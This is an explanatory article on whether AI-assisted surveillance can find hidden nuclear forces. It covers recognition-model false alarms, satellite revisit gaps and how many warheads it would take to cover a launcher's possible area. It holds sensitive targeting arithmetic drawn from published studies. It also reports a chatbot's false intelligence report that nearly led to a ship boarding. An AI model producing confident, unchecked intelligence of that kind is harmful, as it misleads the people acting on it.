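# AI Surveillance of Nuclear Forces and the Erosion of Their Secrecy

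## Why do nuclear forces depend on not being found?

Nuclear-armed states protect many of their weapons by hiding them. Some missiles ride on trucks that can leave their garrisons and hide in forests or tunnels. Others are carried by submarines that stay under water for months. An enemy that could find the trucks and submarines could try to destroy them before they fired. Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence to search satellite images, radio intercepts and underwater sound, work that once took large teams of analysts. This has revived an old argument about how long the weapons can stay hidden.

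### Retaliation and survival

In deterrence by retaliation, a nuclear-armed state threatens to answer an attack with nuclear weapons. The threat fails if the attacker can destroy those weapons first, so the state needs a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A *counterforce* attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and their command instead of its cities. A *disarming first strike* is a counterforce attack meant to leave the victim unable to retaliate at a level the attacker would find unacceptable.

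Nobody has settled how many weapons must survive an attack for a nuclear force to deter one. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), describes an optimistic school of thought in which even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. Albert Wohlstetter, an early American nuclear strategist, was much less optimistic. Long and Green (2015) recount in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* that he saw six obstacles to retaliation, including ones involving bases, communications and attack routes, and thought a force had to overcome all six.

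A weapon can survive an attack in several ways. Engineers can harden its shelter with concrete and steel, so that only a very close hit destroys it. Its owner can build more targets than the attacker has warheads, or defend the targets with interceptors, ships and aircraft. The weapon can move after the attacker has taken aim. It can also survive because the attacker does not know where it is.

Concealment does not protect missiles in silos. Researchers have mapped China's new silo fields from commercial satellite images. Silo forces rely on hardening and numbers, but numbers protect them less than they used to, because one missile can now carry several warheads and threaten up to ten silos. The remaining option is *launch on warning*, which means firing nuclear missiles when an attack is detected, before it lands. The United States and Russia both keep this option, and both insist that it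 is stabilizing, but it forces a hasty decision. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, note that both countries want two independent kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before they authorize a launch, but the whole process still has to fit within a missile's flight time.

Bombers also sit at known places, so they survive by taking off in time or by spreading out over more airfields. Bombers that do neither can be destroyed on the ground. In June 2025, Ukrainian drones probably destroyed seven Russian Tu-95 bombers, according to *Russian Nuclear Weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026), part of a long-running series of force estimates in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

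A mobile launcher, the vehicle that carries, raises and fires a ballistic missile, depends on both movement and concealment. In its garrison it is about as easy to find as a bomber. A missile submarine (SSBN), a nuclear-powered submarine that carries nuclear-armed ballistic missiles, depends almost entirely on concealment. It has no armour that could protect it from a nuclear weapon, and no navy has many of them. Some states also defend their submarines by keeping them in a *bastion*, a protected sea area near home. Hiding gives leaders time, because if they trust that their submarines will survive, they can wait to see whether a warning is real.

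### Who hides the most

The table shows how the nine nuclear-armed states divided their stockpiled warheads in January 2026, according to Kristensen and Korda. The split of Russian land-based missiles comes from the *Bulletin* table *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026), and the Chinese split from adding up the missile types.

| State | Stockpile | Land-based missiles | Submarines | Aircraft | Stored or other |
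|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 1,092 (534 silo, 558 mobile) | 928 on 13 boats | 586 | 1,794 |
| United States | 3,700 | 800 (all silo) | 1,895 on 14 boats | 1,005 | – |
| China | 620 | 509 (221 silo, 288 mobile) | 72 on 6 boats | 20 | 19 |
| France | 290 | – | 240 on 4 boats | 50 | – |
| United Kingdom | 225 | – | 120 on 4 boats | – | 105 |
| India | 190 | 104 | 12 on 3 boats | 48 | 26 |
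| Pakistan | 170 | 126 | – | 36 | 8 |
| Israel | 90 | 50 | 10 on 5 boats | 30 | – |
| North Korea | 60 | up to 60 | none operational | – | – |

These are estimates of warheads assigned to each kind of weapon, and far fewer are ready to fire. Russia's "other" warheads belong to shorter-range and defensive weapons. Israel's submarines are diesel-electric boats that may carry nuclear cruise missiles, so they are not SSBNs in the usual sense. The Russian and American figures have become harder to check since February 2026, when the New START treaty expired and the official data exchanges ended.

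Britain depends the most on concealment. It has no silos or nuclear bombers of its own, and it normally has one submarine at sea, carrying about 40 warheads. An enemy that found and sank that submarine would destroy every British nuclear weapon on patrol. France comes next, with more than four fifths of its stockpile assigned to submarines. Pakistan and North Korea have no operational missile submarines and depend heavily on mobile launchers.

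China assigns about 58 per cent of its warheads to mobile launchers and submarines, and Russia assigns almost the same share of its 2,606 strategic (long-range) warheads. Russia has more to fall back on if these hidden forces are found. It and the United States own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads that the world keeps on high alert, and those on silo missiles could be launched before an attack landed. China stores most of its warheads apart from its missiles. Even so, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, consider it impossible for even a large nuclear power to stop all Chinese retaliation, because the launchers can shelter in tunnels spread across vast mountain areas.

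### What an attacker has to get right

An attacker needs more than one good photograph to find a hidden weapon. It must collect and interpret information about the opponent's forces, which is called intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR), and use that information in a series of steps that ends with destroying the target. The examples below come mostly from Long and Green.

1. **Collect.** A sensor has to cover the right place at the right time. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews with Scud missiles took their orders by landline and courier, which gave American radio eavesdroppers little to pick up.
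2. **Detect.** Something in the data has to stand out from the background, such as the hum of a submarine among the noises of waves and merchant ships.
3. **Classify.** Analysts have to tell a launcher from a fuel tanker or a decoy, and a missile submarine from any other kind. Machine recognition of targets helps mainly with this step and with detection.
4. **Locate.** The position has to be good enough to aim at. Satellites that work out where a radio signal came from may narrow it only to an area several kilometres across.
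5. **Track.** Tracking means keeping the position known continuously, which is harder than detecting a target once. A launcher can drive away minutes after a satellite photographs it.
6. **Strike.** The weapon has to arrive before the target moves. A US Air Force analysis in 1988 found that better procedures could cut the time for re-aiming ten Minuteman missiles to just under 12 minutes, and the flight itself came on top of that.
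7. **Confirm.** The attacker has to learn whether the target is gone. Coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Scud launchers in 1991 without one confirmed kill of a mobile launcher.

The target survives if the attacker fails at any step before the strike. Failing to confirm the result afterward helps only a target that the strike missed, but it may give that target enough time to fire.

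If the steps are independent, their chances of success multiply. Suppose an attacker succeeds nine times out of ten at each of the first six steps. The chance of destroying one launcher is then 0.9⁶, or about 53 per cent. With 99 per cent at every step, it rises to 94 per cent, but the chance of destroying all ten launchers in a small force is still only 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55 per cent.

In practice, failures are correlated, which can help either side. One broken code might expose every launcher, and one good decoy design might protect them all. An attacker can also compensate for weakness in one step with strength in another. If intelligence gives only a rough position, for example, the attacker can cover the whole area with nuclear warheads, provided it has enough of them and fires before the launcher gets out.

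### The Cold War record at sea

Late in the Cold War, most civilian analysts thought that nobody could complete this chain against missiles that moved. Long and Green, two American political scientists, argue that the United States did much better against submarines and mobile missiles than outsiders believed.

As early as the 1950s, the United States was finding Soviet air bases that many strategists at the RAND Corporation, the think tank where much early nuclear theory took shape, assumed it could not find. Through a project called Wringer, it debriefed more than 300,000 people who had come back from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists. U-2 spy planes added photographs, and from 1960 the Corona satellites ended the uncertainty about fixed sites. Andrew Marshall, one of the few at RAND who knew about the intelligence, complained that his colleagues looked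 like "babes in the woods" in front of Air Force audiences.

Submarines were harder to find, and the United States listened for them with the Sound Surveillance System (SOSUS), a network of microphones on the seabed. Sound travels fast in warm surface water, more slowly in the colder water below, and fast again at great depth, where the pressure is high. Sound waves bend towards the slow layer and stay trapped in it, so the microphones could pick up low-frequency noise from hundreds of miles away. Kajiwara, a Keio University researcher who wrote a short history of the system in 2024, explains that analysts ashore compared what they heard with recordings of known submarines, much as police compare fingerprints.

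Geography helped a great deal, because early Soviet submarine missiles had short ranges and boats from the northern bases had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to threaten the United States. SOSUS could locate a boat only roughly, so aircraft and American attack submarines searched the area it indicated. An attack submarine could then follow the boat, in some cases for the whole patrol. If it lost contact, SOSUS and the aircraft could often find the boat again. American submarines followed so closely that they collided with the boats they were trailing at least three times in 1970 alone.

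The Soviet navy adapted by making its boats quieter in the 1970s and 1980s, as Kajiwara describes, and by introducing the Delta class, whose longer-range missiles could reach the United States from bastions near home, in waters too shallow for the deep sound channel. The US Navy responded with ships that towed long lines of microphones, with temporary listening fields, and reportedly with taps on Soviet naval cables. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said that the navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew exactly where they were. Kajiwara quotes a Soviet staff academy lesson, from a 1985 CIA document, that calls SOSUS "a terrible enemy of the Navy".

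The case that the United States could track Soviet missile submarines is strong for the loud boats of the 1960s and early 1970s. For the later years, when the Soviets kept their submarines in defended "bastions" near home, it relies on the recollections of American officers and signs of Soviet anxiety, which are much weaker evidence. Tracking submarines in peacetime also does not prove that a navy could sink all of them within minutes of each other, which nobody has ever tried.

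### Mobile missiles and the Scud problem

There is less evidence about land-based forces. After the Soviet Union deployed the road-mobile SS-25 in 1985, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack such targets. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, the programme was required to destroy at least 50 to 75 per cent of the force. Meeting that standard could still have left a quarter to half of the missiles intact.

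The main method was to intercept communications. An SS-25 travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker and guards, and the people in this convoy had reasons to talk to each other and to headquarters. Over time, eavesdroppers who could read the messages might learn which code name meant which launch site. The Pentagon also paid for a stealthy drone to watch the launchers, but cancelled it when the Cold War ended. How well any of this worked remains mostly secret. Censors blacked out both pages on the subject in the NSA history. One of the few public sources is a Russian officer's account, based on Western press reports, that radio intercepts gave away the rail-mobile SS-24.

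Long and Green think the failed Scud hunt of 1991, which sceptics usually cite, is a poor guide to a search for mobile nuclear missiles. American intelligence had not mapped the Scuds' hiding places beforehand, a Scud weighs less than half as much as an SS-25, and pilots took fewer risks against conventional missiles than they would against nuclear ones. A nuclear attacker could also tolerate a larger error in the target's position. These points are fair, but Long and Green's argument about communications seems weaker. They expect nuclear crews to use the radio because landlines and couriers are slow and tie launchers to fixed points, but a state that fears interception might well accept those drawbacks. They also leave open whether an American first strike would have worked at any point in the Cold War, since intelligence was only one of the obstacles.

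The dispute widened in 2017, when Lieber and Press argued in *The New Era of Counterforce* that technology was making it harder for states in general to hide and protect their arsenals. In the version Lieber presented at King's College London, accurate weapons had undercut hardening, and a revolution in remote sensing had undercut concealment. Critics replied in a letter published by the American Physical Society that better sensors do not settle the question, because the side that hides can also improve, with more varied weapons platforms, electronic warfare and attacks on satellites. They wanted hiders and seekers compared before anyone decided which had the advantage.

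## What does AI add to surveillance?

Armed forces use AI for at least five jobs in surveillance: recognising objects, combining sources, learning patterns of behaviour, pointing sensors and writing reports. These jobs help with different steps of an attack and go wrong in different ways. Most of the public argument about AI surveillance of nuclear forces has focused on recognition, whose errors are also the easiest to measure.

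### Five jobs

Recognition means finding an object in an image or signal and identifying it. The software might draw a box around a vehicle in a satellite photograph and score how likely it is to be a missile launcher. It can also compare two pictures of the same place and mark what has changed. In July 2026 the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, asked companies for AI that could detect changes worldwide, according to Vance's *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions* (2026). The agency wants this for its basic mapping data, but software that can detect a new road could presumably detect a new missile garage too. Similar models sort underwater sounds, provided the microphones pick up enough sound.

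Fusion, the military's term for combining sources, means matching evidence by time and place. A photograph may show a long truck near a wood, and a radio intercept may put a command vehicle in the same area, but neither proves much alone. A speaker in PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* contrasts older military AI, which engineers built for one task using data for that task, with the large language models now used in "decision support systems". These systems combine satellite images, social media posts and intercepted communications.

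Combining surveillance data from different sources no longer takes a large intelligence service. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic said it had stopped an Iran-linked user who was building a system to track American naval forces with its Claude models (Schuler 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*). The user worked from public information, including transponder identifiers and queries for commercial satellite images. A few years ago, this work would have taken a team of analysts. But surface ships are far easier to find than submarines, so the case is only weak evidence about hidden nuclear forces.

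Fusion fails when an important record never reaches the system. In late February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators found that someone had missed an intelligence analyst's note and that computer systems had not exchanged data, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

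A model might learn a garrison's normal behaviour, such as how many vehicles usually leave and at what hours, and then raise an alarm when the pattern changes. The alarm could warn of a launch even if the model had not recognised any single launcher. The model would also raise alarms over exercises and holidays, at least until it had enough examples of them.

Software can also choose where a sensor looks next. If a radar satellite covering a wide area detects a group of vehicles, the software could point a sharper camera at the same spot. This helps tracking more than recognition does, but how soon the second look comes depends on how many satellites there are.

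Finally, language models summarise intercepts, answer analysts' questions and turn notes into finished reports. This affects how quickly an observation, or a mistake, reaches the people who act on it, but it produces no new observations.

### Training and scoring a recognition model

To train a recognition model, engineers collect images in which people have marked the objects of interest, such as launchers. The model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. It takes an image and produces a score between 0 and 1 for "launcher". At first the scores are close to random. After each batch of images, the training program calculates how far the scores were from the right answers and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Engineers then test the model on marked images they kept out of training.

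Someone also has to choose a threshold, the score above which the model raises an alarm. A low threshold catches more launchers and more milk lorries. Three measures describe the result:

- *Recall* is the share of real launchers that the model flags.
- The *false positive rate* is the share of other vehicles that it flags by mistake.
- *Precision* is the share of its alarms that are real launchers.

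Recall and the false positive rate carry over from the test to the field, as long as the images in both look alike. Precision also depends on how rare launchers are, so test results can badly mislead people about it. Suppose that half the vehicles in a test are launchers, and that the model has a recall of 95 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. For every 100 launchers and 100 other vehicles, it raises 95 true alarms and one false one, so its precision is 99 per cent. Precision would be lower in any real country, because launchers make up less than half of the vehicles there.

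### Why most alarms would be false

Take an illustrative region with 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers, and run the same model over all of them. It flags 95 of the 100 launchers. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 99,900 vehicles, which is 999. Out of 1,094 alarms, 95 are real:

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7 per cent

There are so many ordinary vehicles that even a small error rate among them produces far more false detections than there are launchers, although the model is no worse than it was in the test.

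A second source of evidence can greatly increase the share of alarms that are real. Suppose another sensor has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently. If it checks only the 1,094 flagged vehicles, it confirms about 90 of the 95 launchers (95 × 0.95) and about 10 of the 999 other vehicles (999 × 0.01), so about 90 per cent of the remaining alarms are real. However, this two-step check misses about ten launchers in total, compared with five for the first sensor alone.

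An attacker who cannot accept missing ten launchers could react to an alarm from either sensor instead of waiting for both. The two sensors together would then miss a launcher only 0.25 per cent of the time (0.05 × 0.05), but they would flag nearly 2,000 other vehicles.

| Method (illustrative) | Launchers flagged, of 100 | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
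| One sensor | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| Two independent sensors, both must agree | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Two independent sensors, either is enough | nearly 100 | 1,988 | 5% |
| Both must agree, but 100 lookalikes fool both | 90 | 109 | 45% |
| One sensor, search narrowed to 10,000 vehicles | 95 | 99 | 49% |

The fourth row is probably more realistic than the second. A fuel tanker is about the size and shape of a launcher, so it may look like one in both camera and radar images. If only 100 of the 999 false alarms come from vehicles like this, more than half of the confirmed alarms are still false. A radio intercept would be a better second source than another image, because a tanker can look like a launcher without emitting the same radio signals.

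Human observers have the same trouble. During the 1991 hunt for Iraqi Scuds, aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers, and special forces claimed another 20 or so. The US Air Force's survey of the war, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* (Loss, 2019), concluded that most of the objects, and perhaps all, were decoys, tanker trucks or other things with "Scud-like" signatures. For the 2003 war, fifteen American intelligence agencies and commands worked together to mark out likely launch areas, or "Scud baskets", in advance. They were trying to reach the last row of the table.

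False alarms matter less to an attacker with plenty of weapons. Hitting all 1,094 alarms would take at least 1,094 warheads if the vehicles were far apart, and the United States had a little over 1,750 deployed in 2019. Requiring two sensors to agree would cut the list to about 100, so a strike would need far fewer warheads, but an attack on that list would still leave ten launchers untouched.

### Is there enough to train on?

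In 2019 the online magazine *War on the Rocks* published an exchange on whether such models threaten nuclear deterrence. Rafael Loss and Joseph Johnson argued that they do not because the training data are too scarce and poor. Kallenborn, an analyst who studies drone swarms, replied in *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real* (2019) and summarized their argument as "garbage in, garbage out".

Loss and Johnson pointed out that few images of mobile nuclear launchers exist compared with the vast number of pictures of commercial trucks. They thought a machine could not make up for this by reasoning. A person who knows that a launcher is a big truck with a missile on its back can recognise one at first sight, but an image model of 2019 needed many examples. In the longer paper, issued by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Loss concedes that AI could help find mobile launchers but expects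 the gains to remain marginal. A leader who wants to disarm an opponent must be certain of eliminating every weapon, since one surviving warhead could do unacceptable damage, and Loss does not think image recognition can provide this certainty.

Kallenborn accepted most of the technical points but argued that they don't settle the matter, because no armed force uses AI alone. Spies, aircraft and drones gather information that can be used to train a model or as input to it. For instance, unidentified drones had been seen over an American submarine base, and a foreign state could use flights like these to collect pictures. States keep secret how much data they have, so outsiders can't be sure that it is too little. Analysts can check the alarms against other images and use what they know about an opponent's habits to narrow the search. Drones with different kinds of sensors could reduce false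 alarms further.

Kallenborn also argued that an attacker needs only one "window of opportunity" in which it happens to know where all the weapons are. Kallenborn did not expect AI to be a day-to-day danger to hidden forces, and called its likely effect "significant, but not apocalyptic".

The claim about scarce data is weaker now than when it was made. Engineers can now build a three-dimensional computer model of a launcher from parade photographs and generate as many synthetic images of it as they like, from any angle and in any terrain, including simulated radar images. They can also start with a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge collection of unlabelled satellite images. One common training method hides patches of each image and has the network fill them in. Because such a model has already learned what roads, shadows and trucks look like, it needs far fewer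 examples of launchers. Current general-purpose models also accept text as well as images, so an analyst can describe a launcher and its escorts to them. This weakens Loss and Johnson's other argument, that a machine cannot reason about what it has not seen.

It is still difficult to know how good the model is. Suppose an intelligence agency has kept 20 real pictures of camouflaged launchers out of training, and the model finds the launchers in 19 of them. The measured recall is 95 per cent, but with so few pictures the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to nearly 100 per cent. Synthetic images can't narrow this range, because testing on them measures how well the model finds synthetic launchers rather than real ones.

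Research on radar recognition shows the same weakness. The best-known public collection of radar images of military vehicles, MSTAR, dates from the 1990s, and models now identify nearly all the vehicles in its standard test. But the images used for training and testing show the same kinds of vehicle from almost the same angle, in the open and with no attempt to hide them. Accuracy usually drops when the angle, the background or the radar changes, and an attacker would learn by how much only after the opponent's launchers had left their garrisons.

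So Loss and Johnson were wrong about how far the technology could go, but Loss's point about certainty mostly holds. This also weakens Kallenborn's idea of a window. Kallenborn expects any thoughtful attacker to wait until it is confident about where the weapons are, and adds that in a crisis neither side would know whether the window was open. An attacker that cannot measure its recall has little reason for that confidence, though it might still risk a strike if it thought it was about to come under nuclear attack.

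Having analysts check the alarms, as proposed, could take too long. A hundred analysts spending ten minutes on each alarm would need almost two hours to get through the 1,094 in the example, and many of the launchers could have moved by then. Newer models can do part of the checking much faster, but if they are given the same pictures as the first model, they may well make the same mistakes.

### From a secret missile hunt to Maven

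The United States was already working on the problem when Loss and Johnson wrote. In June 2018 Reuters reported that the American military was spending more on secret research into AI that would help it anticipate the launch of a nuclear-capable missile, and track and target mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. More than half a dozen anonymous sources, some of them US officials, described computers that would search satellite images and other data for signs of launch preparations, faster and more accurately than people could. Officials said that several classified programmes were under way, and the few public references to them were in the Pentagon's budget, obscured by jargon. Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, told Reuters that AI lets you "find the needle in the haystack".

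The results are still secret. Much more is public about Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. In 2022 the Pentagon was dividing the project among different offices, and an official complained that Congress was delaying the transfer (Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*).

Its successor, the Maven Smart System, is used much more widely. More than 100,000 people used it by September 2026, according to a Pentagon official cited in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). That month, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems for analysing data, according to Croxton's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). It now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley*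 (2026). The Coast Guard wants it too, as Harper reported in November in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (2026).

These figures measure how widely the military has adopted Maven, not how often it is right, and they count budget officers and analysts looking for missiles equally. Still, they make one of Kallenborn's points stronger than it was in 2019. The data, the software and the people who check the alarms increasingly share one system, so a new recognition model can be used without first building everything around it.

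### The Chinese ship that nearly got boarded

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship. A chatbot had helped to produce the report, as Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed on CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

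According to CNN's account, as summarized by Schuler, an analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot drew on both public information and classified signals intelligence, but its answer about what the ship was carrying was wrong. The analyst then had AI write up this answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made it look like ordinary, checked work.

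According to CNN's report, as excerpted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials found the mistake only just before the operation, when they examined the underlying intelligence. One source said the intelligence report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war".

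The story depends on four anonymous sources. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered its questions. US Central Command, which runs American forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

If the account is right, the error differs from a false alarm in an image model because the analyst probably had no measured error rate for a chatbot reading a ship's manifest. An engineer can measure how often an image model mistakes a tanker for a launcher, and raise the threshold if it happens too often. The base rate should also have worried people, because very few ships carry parts for nuclear weapons, so even a fairly reliable method would produce mostly false reports of them. Although the analyst used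 AI twice, the second use added no evidence, and an officer who read the finished report could not easily tell that it was based on one chatbot's answer.

People caught the mistake, as Kallenborn expected human checks to do, but only after the aircraft had taken off. A cargo ship is also slow and easy to keep in sight. Officers with a report of a missile launcher, and perhaps a quarter of an hour before it moved, would have much less chance to check the original intercepts.

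IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to let inspectors general investigate reported failures of military AI. Their letter also cited reports that an AI targeting platform had used outdated geographical data in a strike on Minab, in Iran. IANS notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish either failure. CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no common standard for checking the systems' output.

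## Can satellites and AI keep track of mobile missile launchers?

A satellite in low orbit has a missile launcher in view for only a few minutes. An attacker has to know where the launcher will be when a weapon arrives, which may be half an hour or more after the last picture. AI can shorten the time it takes to search the picture, but it cannot make the next satellite arrive sooner. Researchers who have done the calculations disagree about whether launchers can escape between satellite passes, mostly because they consider different countries and missile forces that are run differently.

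### What each kind of satellite detects

Mobile missile launchers are small targets for satellites. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li, 2007) estimates from published photographs that the launcher for China's DF-31 missile is about 18 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. In an optical image with half-metre pixels, it covers about 36 by 5 pixels, which gives a recognition model some detail to use. With four-metre pixels, it is only four or five pixels long and less than one wide. Optical satellites also need daylight and a clear sky. Infrared cameras work at night, but heavy cloud blocks them too.

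Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud because the satellite sends out its own radio pulses and records the echoes. Radar waves are tens of thousands of times longer than light waves, so a sharp radar picture would normally need an antenna far too big for a satellite. SAR instead combines echoes from many points along the satellite's path, as if one antenna stretched the whole way. The calculation assumes that the scene stays still, so without extra processing, a moving truck appears smeared or in the wrong place.

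Moving-target radar uses the movement itself. An echo from a vehicle that is approaching or receding comes back at a slightly different frequency:

frequency shift = 2 × speed towards or away from the radar / wavelength

When a launcher drives straight at the radar at 40 km/h (11.1 metres per second), it shifts the frequency of a 3-centimetre signal by about 740 cycles per second, out of some 10 billion. The radar filters out echoes with the same shift as the ground, so it loses a launcher that is parked or is driving across its line of sight, neither approaching nor receding. Li calculated that a planned American radar would lose a launcher moving at 20 km/h whenever the launcher's direction was within about 7 degrees of perpendicular to the line of sight, typically for 36 to 100 seconds. If that happened at a busy junction, the radar operators might not know which vehicle to follow afterwards.

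| Sensor | Night | Cloud | Parked launcher | Moving launcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| SAR | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only with extra processing |
| Moving-target radar | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, unless it crosses the line of sight |

None of these sensors can detect a launcher inside a tunnel. Hills and buildings also block the view, especially for a satellite low in the sky. Li calculated that if a launcher drives three metres from a row of ten-metre buildings, a radar on the far side must be at least 51 degrees above the horizon to detect it. Above 70 degrees, the echo from the ground directly below the radar drowns out other echoes. The radar can therefore detect the launcher across only 19 degrees, about a quarter of the roughly 80 degrees in which it could otherwise work. With trees on both sides of the road, the chance of detection falls to almost nothing. These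 estimates favour the driver, who would have to know which side the satellite will pass on and keep the buildings in between.

### The satellites in orbit

Commercial satellites have become much cheaper and more numerous. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares the French SPOT satellites of the late 1980s with those of the American company Planet. A SPOT satellite weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million and had a resolution of about ten metres. Planet's SkySats weigh 110 kilograms, cost less than $5 million each and have a resolution of half a metre. In 2024 there were 21 SkySats, which could photograph a given place six times a day on average, and Planet intended to raise that rate to 30 times a day. Planet also had more than 150 smaller satellites that photographed the whole Earth every day at four-metre resolution.

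Even 30 pictures a day leave an average of 48 minutes between them, and optical satellites take most of their useful pictures in daylight, so radar has to fill the gaps. The Finnish company ICEYE alone has launched more than 60 small radar satellites, some of which can show details well under half a metre across. But small satellites have only enough power to run their radars for a few minutes per orbit, and their sharpest pictures cover narrow areas. Sixty of them are far too few to watch every road in a large country.

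Governments disclose less about their satellites. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, has launched more than 200 small ones since 2023 but does not publish what sensors they carry. China launched more than 400 satellites in the two years before Fetter and Sankaran wrote, partly for military surveillance and targeting. It also has a radar satellite about 35,800 kilometres up, high enough to stay over the same region. Chen reports in *3 satellites to track all* (South China Morning Post) that this satellite followed a Japanese-flagged oil tanker through rough seas. The tanker was about 340 metres long, nearly 19 times the length of a launcher, and had no tree cover.

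The United States has wanted moving-target radar in orbit for decades. In 1998 it began Discoverer II, a plan for 24 satellites to follow mobile targets from "birth-to-death". Congress ended the programme in 2000, and the Pentagon cancelled its successor in 2008. Interest revived as the Air Force retired JSTARS, the aircraft that had carried its main moving-target radar over battlefields. By May 2026 SpaceX had won a $4.16 billion contract for satellites that detect moving aircraft, and the Space Force wants the first version in service in 2028. The Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office are also working on a system for ground vehicles, the kind needed to track missile launchers. Success against aircraft would not prove that satellites could follow launchers, because an airliner moves at about 900 km/h, which makes its echo much easier to separate from the ground's than a truck's.

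### How far a launcher gets between looks

Suppose a satellite detects a launcher, and the next one comes over 24 minutes later. At 40 km/h, the launcher can drive up to 16 kilometres in that time. If it can go in any direction, it may be anywhere in a circle of

π × 16² ≈ 800 square kilometres

The search area grows with the square of the time, so halving the interval cuts the area to a quarter. A road map narrows the search even more. If the launcher must stay on one known road and could have gone either way, the attacker has to search only 32 kilometres of it.

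An attacker with enough nuclear warheads could try to cover the whole area. Li used a published estimate that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys a launcher within 2.875 kilometres. One warhead therefore covers 5.75 kilometres of road or, allowing for overlap between neighbouring circles, about 16.5 square kilometres of open country. The table below applies these figures to a launcher driving at 40 km/h. The third case uses Li's average road density for China, 0.17 kilometres of road per square kilometre.

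| Minutes since last seen (illustrative) | Possible area | Warheads, any direction | Warheads, average road network | Warheads, one known road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50 km² | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 201 km² | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| 24 | 804 km² | 49 | 24 | 6 |
| 38 | 2,016 km² | 122 | 60 | 9 |

The last row accounts for the launcher's movement while the missile is in the air. A submarine-launched missile needs about 14 minutes to fly 4,000 kilometres. If the attacker fires just before the next satellite arrives, the launcher has had 24 + 14 = 38 minutes to move by the time the missile lands. Checking the picture could take analysts another ten minutes, and this is the delay that AI can reduce.

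An attacker can shrink the area further by using AI to learn the launcher crews' habits. Suppose a model trained on data from years of exercises shows that launchers leaving a certain garrison turn north four times out of five. The attacker could then cover only the northern half of the known road, with three warheads instead of six in the 24-minute case. But it would miss one launcher in five, and more if the crews noticed the habit and changed it.

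### Lieber and Press on North Korea

In 2017, Lieber and Press made the best-known argument in favor of the side hunting mobile launchers. They imagined an American-led operation against a small force of North Korean mobile missiles that stayed in hardened shelters in peacetime and partly dispersed in a conflict. They combined a digital map of North Korea's roads with satellite orbits and terrain to calculate how much of the road network each satellite could observe.

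Lieber and Press assumed that a radar satellite could detect truck-sized moving vehicles in a strip 150 kilometres wide. They noted that new processing techniques already allowed civilian satellites to do this, and that secret ones might do better. Mountains hide some roads, but a satellite passing within 1,500 kilometres to either side of the Korean peninsula could observe about 90 per cent of the roads on average. Each satellite makes about 2.5 such passes a day. If the United States and its allies pooled their military and intelligence radar satellites, of which Lieber and Press counted twenty, the time between passes could fall to 24 minutes.

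The 24-minute average gap between passes applies to the most favourable case, and real passes bunch together because satellites launched by different countries for different purposes are not evenly spaced. If passes came at random times with the same average, about one gap in seven would last longer than 48 minutes. A crew that knew the orbits could wait for one of these longer gaps.

Lieber and Press modelled drones as well as satellites. They found that radars on four drones flying continuously 80 kilometres outside North Korean territory could watch 54 per cent of the country's roads. Four stealthy drones inside the country, each given five minutes to fly towards a suspected launcher, could examine targets along 84 per cent of the roads. Together, the two groups could cover 97 per cent.

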